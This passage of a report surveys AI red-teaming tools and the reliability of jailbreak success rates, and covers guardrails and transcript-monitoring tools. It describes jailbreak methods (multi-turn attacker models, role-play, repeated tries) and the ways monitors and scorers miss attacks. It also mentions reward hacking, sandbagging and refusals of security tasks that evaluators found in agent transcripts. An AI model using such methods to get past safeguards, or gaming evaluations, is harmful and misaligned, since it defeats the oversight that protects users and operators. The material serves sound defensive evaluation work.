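PyRIT makes some of this easier because, according to Lopez Munoz and colleagues, it can connect to complete applications through web requests and through Playwright, a program that controls a browser. The bank still has to write the code that plants the letter and removes it after each run. An old letter left in the index may turn up in the next test and distort the result. The team also needs someone who knows which documents are confidential, since a general-purpose scorer can't distinguish a board paper from a public annual report.

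For the permissions test, a unique marker in each restricted document would let a simple phrase match catch direct quotations. To catch paraphrases, the bank would need a scorer that compares the answer with the document. It therefore needs two kinds of scorer for one threat, and a ready-made scan would be unlikely to include both.

Starting with the scan would still be sensible for the bank. A scan costs little, and if the model follows nearly every planted instruction, the bank can choose another model before paying for a more elaborate test.

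### Changes since the founding papers

Most of garak's original probes sent stored prompts in a fixed order. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that this made a test brittle and limited what it could find. They also worried that stored prompts would become less effective as developers trained models to resist them. They therefore trained an attacker model from GPT-2, a small, old language model, using the turns in human red-teaming conversations that had led to toxic answers. It elicited toxic text from every model they tested. The rate was 26.7% for the open model OPT 6.7B, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5.

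The newer attackers are more capable. garak now includes GOAT, a multi-turn method in which an attacker model reviews the target's response and its own goal, picks a strategy and writes the next message. By default, it selects five goals at random and takes up to five turns on each. The developers advise using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills several roles may miss successful attacks.

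A default garak scan runs neither GOAT nor the probe for agents with tools, probably because both need a second model and many more calls. The "adaptive attacks" probe is based on the random-search method by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but garak's documentation describes it as using only templates and a stored set of requests, so it is less adaptive than its name suggests. garak can now run attacks that respond to the target, but a user who runs it with default settings probably still gets mostly fixed ones. According to NVIDIA, a default scan in the 2024 version ran every probe. It now runs only those that the developers have marked as active. garak's *Writing a Probe* makes this choice part of creating a probe, so default results depend on what the developers think belongs in a routine test.

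The developers are also trying to make the threat model less rigid. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* separates a technique, such as asking the model to play someone's grandmother, from an intent, such as getting it to give out product keys, so a tester can use one technique for many intents. The feature also checks what the model does without any attack, which would show whether the play scene in the shop example had made a difference. In July 2026, the developers described the feature as experimental and incomplete. In a related project, described in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they test the detectors on answers that already have correct labels.

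PyRIT's developers similarly separated objectives from prompts in version 0.10.0. Microsoft's *Releases* explains that earlier versions used one data type for both. An objective might be to get an offensive joke, while a prompt might pursue it through a story about a grandmother. Both projects found that tests are easier to reuse when the attacker's goal is stored separately from the wording.

The same PyRIT release laid the groundwork for a command-line scanner. PyRIT now combines that scanner with the original framework and CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for manual testing. Its ready-made scenarios cover harmful content and data leakage, among other risks. The scanner takes more setup than garak's because the user first has to register the targets, scorers and datasets. PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, also included techniques taken from garak, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.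 The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT works for red-teaming agents.

The two tools have therefore become more alike. A team can use PyRIT as a scanner by running one of its standard scenarios, but it then gets a fixed threat model, as it would from garak. It can also extend garak with its own probes, though writing them involves much of the work that using a framework requires.

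### Promptfoo, Giskard and other tools

Some of the other tools are meant to make tests easier to repeat or closer to the application. The table lists the latest versions available in November or early December 2026. The details for Promptfoo, Inspect and Giskard's library come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

| Tool | Owner | License | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
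| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 for the open-source library | giskard-agents 1.0.6; Hub 3.0.0 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 |

Promptfoo users describe the target and the tests in a configuration file. They can store the file with the application's code and run the tests automatically at every release. If the bank changes its instructions to the model, it can find out before release whether an attack that used to fail now works. Stored tests may become less effective, as the suffixes in Du and colleagues' experiment did after fine-tuning. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, enough to run a set of 500 probes 20 times.

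Giskard's original scan had a language model write test inputs from a short description of the application. For the bank, this would produce questions about accounts and internal rules, which are more realistic than a request to summarize facts about the Eiffel Tower. The description alone would not give the scan access to the bank's index or permissions list. Giskard's commercial Hub was built around chatbots until version 3.0, which the company's *Release Notes* (2026) announced in September 2026. Users can now test any system that exchanges data in JSON, a common text format, and attach one of 21 built-in checks to any turn of a conversation, not only the last.

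Meta's CyberSecEval is a set of security benchmarks, best known for testing whether models write insecure code. A model writes or completes a program, which is then checked against rules for known insecure patterns. Unlike a language model that judges prose, these rules always give the same result for the same code, but they can miss flaws that don't match a known pattern. CyberSecEval would be of little use for the bank's assistant, which doesn't write code. It would be more relevant if the bank's programmers used a coding assistant.

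Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with a graphical interface for manual red teaming, in which a tester can send the same prompt to several models and compare their answers. The interface makes it easier for people who don't write code to take part. A bank's compliance staff, for example, may be better than its engineers at recognizing a harmful answer about a loan. The project is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi.

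Inspect is a general harness for evaluating language models and agents. A test consists of a dataset, a "solver" that sets out the steps the model goes through, and a scorer. A team can use Inspect for red teaming by putting attacks in the dataset and scoring the answers, but it has to supply the attacks and the threat model itself, much as it would with PyRIT. Inspect makes most sense for a team that already uses it to measure what a model can do and wants its security tests in the same logs.

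## How reliable the reported attack success rates are, 2024–2026

The attack success rates that scanners and frameworks report depend on the tool as well as the model, though readers often treat them as properties of the model alone. Different tools can therefore give different rates for the same model. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval on four models, using about 5,000 prompts. They labeled more than 1,000 of the answers by hand to check the tools' scorers.

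### Four tools on the same models

The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that each tool's own scorer counted as successful:

| Tool | Prompts | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55 | 39 | 59 | 73 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49 | 45 | 47 | 51 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Giskard | 90 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 57 |

The attack success rate against GPT-4o is 8% with one tool and 55% with another. Which model is weakest also depends on the tool. Command R was the easiest to jailbreak in three of the tests, but PyRIT's attacks succeeded against it only 8% of the time.

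Much of this variation comes from differences in the prompts the tools sent rather than from scoring errors. Success rates also vary by attack within a single tool. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, five times as often as its jailbreak prompts, but the 45% figure is based on only 20 conversations, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 26% to 66%.

The hand labels showed that scoring errors also contributed. In the worst case, garak's scorers misjudged 37% of the successful attacks. For example, one model answered that it was willing to produce unethical content, but the scorer counted this as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical". Another scorer checked for a fictional character's name followed by a colon, so it recorded a failed attack when the model played the character but left out the colon.

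The most reliable scorers were the language models used by Giskard and PyRIT, but they also made mistakes. In one case, the answer first refused and then gave the forbidden advice. The scorer detected the advice but still recorded a refusal because it counted any refusal as enough.

Newer releases have replaced every version tested, including garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, so the percentages are not evidence about the current tools. Brokman and colleagues' main recommendation still makes sense. They proposed counting a weakness as covered only if the scanner's scorer reaches a minimum accuracy on it.

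### One try or 392

Two rates can also differ because researchers counted successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested their own method, generation exploitation, against GCG on Llama 2 13B. Generation exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, so Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

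Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, without changing the model's weights. Huang and colleagues collected eight answers with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. They used one classifier to pick the most harmful-looking answer and a second to decide whether it was a success. In effect, the method succeeded if any of the 392 answers did. For GCG, they collected a single answer using the final suffix from the search.

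These rules measure different things. With a 1% chance per try, a request's chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

The same request therefore counts as a near-certain success under one rule and a near-certain failure under the other. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. They suggest a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked. The published figures don't show which method would score higher on that test.

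Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single try was about 0.2 under nearly every combination. But the rate at which at least one of 49 tries succeeded rose with temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random.

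Both can be true because the success rate over many tries depends on how the chances of success are spread across the requests, as with the shop's chatbot. In Chouldechova and colleagues' data, many requests became less likely to succeed as the temperature rose, but fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

### Plain repetition as a baseline

If repeated tries can raise a rate this much, an elaborate jailbreak needs to do better than repeating the unaltered request. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each but tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 of those requests and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, which achieved a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

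Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that repetition beats most of the methods, because they used a different scorer from Chu and colleagues. But their result shows that a paper reporting the best of many tries should include repetition as a baseline. In the shop example, the second run, with unaltered requests, would therefore need as many tries as the play scene.

The 0.83 is also high because many of the requests were fairly harmless. Chu and colleagues reported that 31% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B at the first try, with no attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Only one would clearly break the policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The success rates above 0.80 that Chu and colleagues reported in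 this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore poor evidence for their conclusion that the models failed to enforce the policy.

Comparisons between kinds of harm, such as crime and hate speech, have the same weakness as comparisons between garak's probes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that current practice has no principled way to make the two sets of requests equally difficult. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets represented what real users send.

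### What counts as a success

Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sometimes could not reproduce the success rates reported in papers. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. Newer models may also resist old attacks better, and some attacks don't transfer well to other models.

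*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) shows how much the definition of success can affect the reported rate. It applied two definitions to the same answers from a multi-turn attack on six models. Under a lenient rule, which required an answer to pass only one critical item on a checklist, the success rates were 97.6% to 100%. Under a strict rule, which required complete and usable detail, they were 66.7% to 78.6%. Either rule could be right for a particular threat model. A company worried about embarrassing screenshots might choose the lenient rule, while a test of whether models help with weapons needs something closer to the strict one.

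### How scorer errors change the rate

Even with a clear definition, the scorer will sometimes apply it wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a test with one try per request:

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, the one a perfect judge would find. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the scorer counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The formula follows from adding the share of all attacks that succeed and are counted, α × TPR, to the share that fail but are counted anyway, (1 − α) × FPR.

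In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems have the same true success rate, 0.5, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. The expected rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These numbers imply the following results for 100 attacks on each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Counted as successes | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failed attacks | 50 | 50 |
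| Counted as successes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The scorer makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on system A most are successful attacks it missed, while on system B most are false alarms. System B therefore looks 14 percentage points less safe, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. If a paper reports only the scorer's accuracy, readers can't tell whether a difference between two models is real.

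Evidence suggests that scorers make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that two scorers often mistook a type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two scorers with human judgments on five models. A GPT scorer's agreement with people was especially low on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged many harmless answers as harmful.

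The scorer's errors can also depend on the attack. Suffixes that look like gibberish may cause a model to give a rambling answer that sounds harmful but has no useful content, and some scorers count this as a success. An attack may then get a higher rate because the scorer wrongly counts its outputs as successes more often.

Changing the scorer can reverse which of two models appears safer. In another result that Chouldechova and colleagues take from Andriushchenko and colleagues, the same attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% under a scorer based on ChatGPT.

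### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The two results are equal, as they should be.

Estimating a scorer's error rates requires answers labeled by people. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had their own red-teamers label 600 jailbreak attempts on models from four leading developers. The automated scoring agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so its FPR was 0.023 and its TPR was 0.764. With this scorer, a measured rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of (0.20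 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 24%.

The correction is more important for the leaderboard's main result, the number of "universal" jailbreaks, because a jailbreak qualifies only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. If the scorer missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 76.4% on average, and a measured 75% would mean a true rate of 98%. The leaderboard's standard may therefore be much stricter than it looks, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks.

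The correction is undefined if TPR and FPR are equal, because the scorer then accepts real successes and failures equally often. It gives a negative rate if the measured ASR is below the FPR. For instance, the shop's measured 12% would become −7% with the scorer's error rates from system A. A negative result means either that chance had a large effect or that the error rates don't apply to these answers.

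The error rates reported for the MLCommons benchmark's scorer are inconsistent with the benchmark's results. Maple and colleagues found that their scorer missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of all answers. But on the eight models in the benchmark, it flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks. Correcting the jailbreak figure for the reported error rates gives a true rate of −42%, which is impossible.

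The most likely explanation is that the labeled answers differed from those in the benchmark. They came from 15 requests and 12 models, whereas the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. If the scorer does better than chance, the formula implies that it flagged at most about 11% of the safe answers to plain requests and 19% of those to jailbreaks. The increase from 11.08% to 18.65% may still reflect a real effect of the attacks, but the published error rates can't be used to correct it. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without. The possible reasons Maple and colleagues list include scorer behavior, genuine robustness, and models refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak.

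The way testers choose answers to label can also distort the error rates. Most attacks on a well-defended model fail, so a random sample would contain few successes, and testers often label equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers instead. Suppose a scorer accepts 100 of 1,000 answers, 95 of them real successes, and rejects 900, 90 of them real successes. The true success rate is 18.5%, and the scorer misses 90 of the 185 successes, or 49%. In a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, about 95 and 10 would be real successes, so the scorer would appear to miss only 10 of 105, or 9.5%. Correcting the measured success rate of 10% with the sample's error rates would lower it to about 6%, further from the true 18.5%.

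A tester can avoid this mistake by weighting each group by its share of the full run. In this example, the scorer accepted 10% of the answers and rejected 90%. Attacks had succeeded in 95% of the accepted answers and 10% of the rejected ones, so the estimated success rate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 18.5%. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 answers so that half had been accepted by the scorer and half rejected, so their published error rates may not hold for a complete run.

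Finally, the correction widens the margin of error because it divides by TPR − FPR, and uncertainty about those two rates widens it further. With a difference of 0.6, as for systems A and B, a margin of 8 percentage points becomes at least 13. Chouldechova and colleagues advise testers to report the scorer's performance separately for each target and each attack method. This is the right standard, but it requires much more labeling than most testers do. A few hundred labels may be enough to check the scorer on one model, but not on every combination of ten attacks and eight models.

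### Language-model scorers compared with people

Some recent tests suggest that good automated scorers agree with people fairly well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six scorers on the same two sets of human-labeled answers. Five used the same general language model, so that any differences among them came from the scoring method. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

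On the first set of 400 answers, JADES was the most accurate at 92.3%. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%, and HarmBench reached 88.3%. The scorers that use a single overall verdict from a language model did worse. JADES and this set of answers came from the same research, which might have given JADES an advantage, but it also did best on the second set, which came from a competitor.

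The second set had 330 answers and no outright refusals, and only 73 of the answers were real successes. A scorer called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on it, but a scorer that rejected every answer would have been 78% accurate. Only 64.7% of the answers that JailbreakBench accepted were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it accepted 85 answers, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 successes. The two kinds of error partly canceled out, so the measured success rate would have been 26%, close to the true 22%. The errors would have mattered more to a tester who used the verdicts to decide which failures to fix, since about a third of the accepted answers were not real successes.

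*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four scorers with about 6,600 human labels, covering five attacks on four open models. When half the answers were harmful and half harmless, the scorers did only slightly better on average than guessing, which would be right half the time. HarmBench, one of the better scorers in Mu's test, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of the time on similar answers from a Gemma model.

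Part of the difference comes from how the researchers selected the answers. They had people label only answers that another scorer had already marked as harmful. This excluded clear refusals, which are easy to score, and kept any harmless answers that the other scorer had got wrong. "A coin flip" therefore describes performance on difficult cases, not on a complete run. For example, a scorer that correctly judges 900 clear refusals and 55 of 100 difficult answers is 95.5% accurate overall.

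The result still matters because the successes are usually among the difficult answers. If 50 of those 100 are real successes, the true rate is 5%, and 45 mistakes could put the measured rate far from it. The selection probably doesn't fully explain the result, since HarmBench did well on Mu's second set, which also had no refusals. The two studies also used different models and attacks, which can alter a scorer's error rates.

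Combining several scorers is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that scorers sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and that when all the others misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually did too. The correction formula can't make a weak scorer's results precise. If a scorer is right 59% of the time on an equal mix of successful and failed attacks, TPR − FPR is 0.18, and the correction multiplies the margin of error by more than five.

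Repeated tries make these errors worse. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request in these tests and succeeds if the scorer accepts any of the answers. In one comparison it had the highest measured success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the scorer's precision, the share of accepted answers that people also considered harmful. This adjustment can only lower a rate, because it removes false successes but doesn't add back any real ones that the scorer missed. The drop in rank is still good evidence that Best-of-N gained more from scoring errors than the other attacks.

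The same effect could have inflated both the 0.83 for plain repetition and REPRO's 100%. Even at Timm and colleagues' false positive rate of 2.3%, 50 independent tries have a 69% chance of producing at least one false success. Errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the real effect smaller. Testers can reduce this inflation by collecting several accepted answers to each request before counting a success, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, or by having a person read the accepted answer.

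Human labelers also disagree with each other. In the MLCommons project, nine people labeled the same 40 answers, and their final verdicts had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement. Reliability was only 0.54 on whether an answer treated the harmful act as acceptable, and 0.63 on whether it gave real help. One person labeled the rest of the 859 answers. Differences of a few percentage points between a scorer and human labelers may therefore reflect disagreements that people would also have with each other.

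An imperfect scorer can still support a comparison if its errors don't change the result. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested this for image-based jailbreaks. A person labeled 250 answers from four versions of the attack, including extra answers near the scorer's cutoff, where mistakes were most likely. The person and the scorer agreed on only 80%. The researchers then weighted the labels by how common each kind of answer was and estimated how much human scoring would change each success rate. The estimated changes ranged from −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, and none of the paper's main rankings reversed. This check takes far less work than labeling every answer.

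### When no rate is needed

Defenders of red teaming usually answer these criticisms by saying that it doesn't have to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and describe some red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen and may reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. Their objections apply only to comparisons of success rates.

Showing that an attack can succeed takes much less evidence than measuring how often it does. One confirmed record of the shop's chatbot giving away a customer's address is enough, whatever the scorer's error rate, and even if the tester made 392 attempts, provided a real attacker could make as many. The scorer only has to pick out answers worth reading. Even JailbreakBench would be useful for this, since about two-thirds of the answers it accepted in Mu's second set were real successes.

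Timm and colleagues use a similar argument to defend their leaderboard. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four models and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They argue that a model with any universal jailbreak in a field such as biological weapons needs better safeguards, so the exact number matters little. The argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini. But finding no jailbreaks doesn't show that the other two models are safe, because the scorer misses many successful attacks and the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

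Showing that an attack can succeed also doesn't establish which of two models is safer, or whether a fix has worked. A refusal of the old prompt is weak evidence of a fix, as is the failure of stored suffixes after an update. The tester has to search for new attacks on both the old and new versions, using the same requests, number of tries and definition of success. Someone then has to label answers from both versions, because the fix may have changed the chatbot's style, and so the mistakes the scorer makes.

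## Monitoring tools and their part in red teaming, 2023–2026

A red team may test a chatbot for a few weeks, but the public then uses it for months or years. Monitoring tools cover this longer period, and red teams use them too. Classifiers and guardrails check messages as they arrive, tracing tools record what the system did, and transcript-search programs look through the records for odd behavior.

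### Classifiers and guardrails

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. Its input has four parts: a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category's code. In one example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo counts as criminal planning. Operators can also set a threshold on the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe". A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

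Meta's red team labeled 13,997 prompts and responses for the model, and three quarters of them went into training. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories it was given. Operators can therefore change the rules by editing the list. The original six categories covered violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. The shop from the earlier examples would have to add a privacy category, since a chatbot that reveals a customer's address doesn't clearly violate any of the six.

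NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, sits between the user and the model. Developers write its rules in a language called Colang. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) explain that a language model first reduces each message to a short standard phrase, such as "ask about refund". If a rule matches the phrase, the rule determines the next step; otherwise, the language model chooses one. Separate moderation checks can stop a message before it reaches the chatbot or an answer before it reaches the user. In an early test with GPT-3.5, these checks raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to almost 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The toolkit can now also check an agent's tool calls, according to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, and can check a message without generating a reply, so testers can measure the guardrail on its own.

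Guardrails do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts from 21 attack categories. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an overall accuracy of 85.3%, with 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that about nine in ten prompts were public, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those. Young suggests the models may have been trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder. Two of the ten models sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking the request.

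### A million messages a day

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks. Its classifier detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages:

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

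Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. In general, if π is the share of messages that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages, the same classifier would raise about 91 alarms, and 99% of them would be real. The share is this high because harmless messages make up only half of the test set, but nearly all of the messages in the live service. For half the alarms to be real in the live service, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

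Measured rates are higher than that. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool on one set of harmless prompts. At those rates, this service would have roughly 1,000, 6,000 and 22,000 false alarms a day. The rate also depends on the prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of ordinary prompts and 2.2% of prompts from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

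A very low false-alarm rate is hard to establish with a small test. JBShield, another guardrail in *HE-Guardrail*, rejected only one of 1,805 harmless prompts. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.31%, or 100 to 3,100 false alarms a day at a million harmless prompts a day. JBShield also used a more permissive rule, which lowered its false-alarm rate but stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

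The effect of an alarm also depends on how the operator handles it. If the guardrail blocks every flagged message, about 10,000 harmless messages a day go unanswered. If people review every flagged message instead, at two minutes each, the work takes 336 hours a day and requires about 42 full-time reviewers. A red team looking for new attacks could expect to find only two attacks in 200 randomly chosen alarms.

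A second check would help. One that kept 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave 81 attacks and 100 harmless messages, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if they are similar classifiers.

### Tracing tools

Tracing tools, such as LangSmith, Arize Phoenix and MLflow, record what happened without judging it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list what such records can contain: prompts, answers, written reasoning, tool calls and their results, times, errors and the number of tokens used. An operator can calculate the cost from the tokens. Here is an invented trace from the shop's chatbot, at a price of $2 per million tokens:

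| Step | What happened | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks where a neighbor's parcel, order 5512, is going | | |
| 2 | The model calls the order-lookup tool | 1,400 | $0.0028 |
| 3 | The tool returns the neighbor's address | | |
| 4 | The model gives the customer the address | 1,600 | $0.0032 |

The final answer shows only that the chatbot revealed an address. The trace also shows that the lookup tool returned the address without checking who was asking, so training the model to refuse would leave that flaw in place. The cost column can reveal a different kind of failure, such as an agent that repeats the same expensive call hundreds of times. Because the trace now contains the neighbor's address too, the shop has to restrict who can read it.

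### Searching transcripts

*Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* notes that a single agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so people can't read many of them in full. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, uses language models to search them. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common procedure in which a model answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open nonexistent files, and a later step groups the answers by cause. To measure how common a behavior is, the user can turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed criteria that a model can apply consistently.

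The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. It analyzes transcripts with "scanners", which may match words or ask a language model a question about the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can analyze records from Inspect and from several tracing tools, including the three above.

Dubois and colleagues used Scout to find out why a model had done unexpectedly badly on 40 security challenges, each run ten times. In some transcripts, the agent declined steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. The researchers then had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 labeled samples. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms,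 was 0.998 out of 1 for detecting any refusal.

These are excellent results for a fairly easy task. One researcher supplied the labels. The team also revised a definition after reading the results and checked the revision against the same samples, which is a weaker test than using new transcripts. Subtler behavior, such as a model deliberately underperforming, would be harder to label and find. Early versions of the scanner also sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, much like the guardrails that answered harmful requests.

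Transcript search can also show whether a test measured what its designers intended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used it to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Its reviewer models receive the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and in one set of results CAISI counted a detection when the average was 5 or higher. The evaluator METR uses Scout scanners to check completed evaluations for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), deliberate underperformance and broken test environments, as METR's *Running Scout Scans* shows.

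### Guardrails as part of the target

If a product has a guardrail, a test of the product should normally include it. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* shows how much this can change the result. NVIDIA ran garak on a sample chatbot based on Llama 3.3 70B, first without protection, then adding written instructions, dialogue rules and moderation checks in turn. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed in five of the 16 groups of tests:

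| Attacks | No protection | Instructions | Plus dialogue rules | Plus moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Instructions hidden in other text | 99 | 29 | 99 | 100 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 16 | 27 | 25 | 100 |
| TAP prompts | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Contentious topics | 45 | 13 | 45 | 47 |

The full set of protections did best or tied for best in every group, but most TAP attacks still succeeded. The written instructions alone made the results worse in 12 of the 16 groups. They may have made the chatbot more vulnerable, or changed its style in a way that garak's detectors misread. However, NVIDIA says such instructions can reduce attack success, and they improved most results in its older run with GPT-3.5. NVIDIA didn't test whether the protections blocked legitimate requests, so a guardrail that blocked every message would score 100% throughout the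 table.

Testing a whole product doesn't show which part stopped an attack. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguished the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals by counting the guardrail's fixed refusal message separately. In a realistic text setting, they put two open models behind the same guardrail and sent each model 100 attacks of each of two types. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. The models might also have refused some of the blocked requests, so these shares don't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented. Measuring that would require repeating the attacks without the guardrail. The shares still matter to a company that plans to replace the model and keep the guardrail.

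### The same classifier as guardrail and scorer

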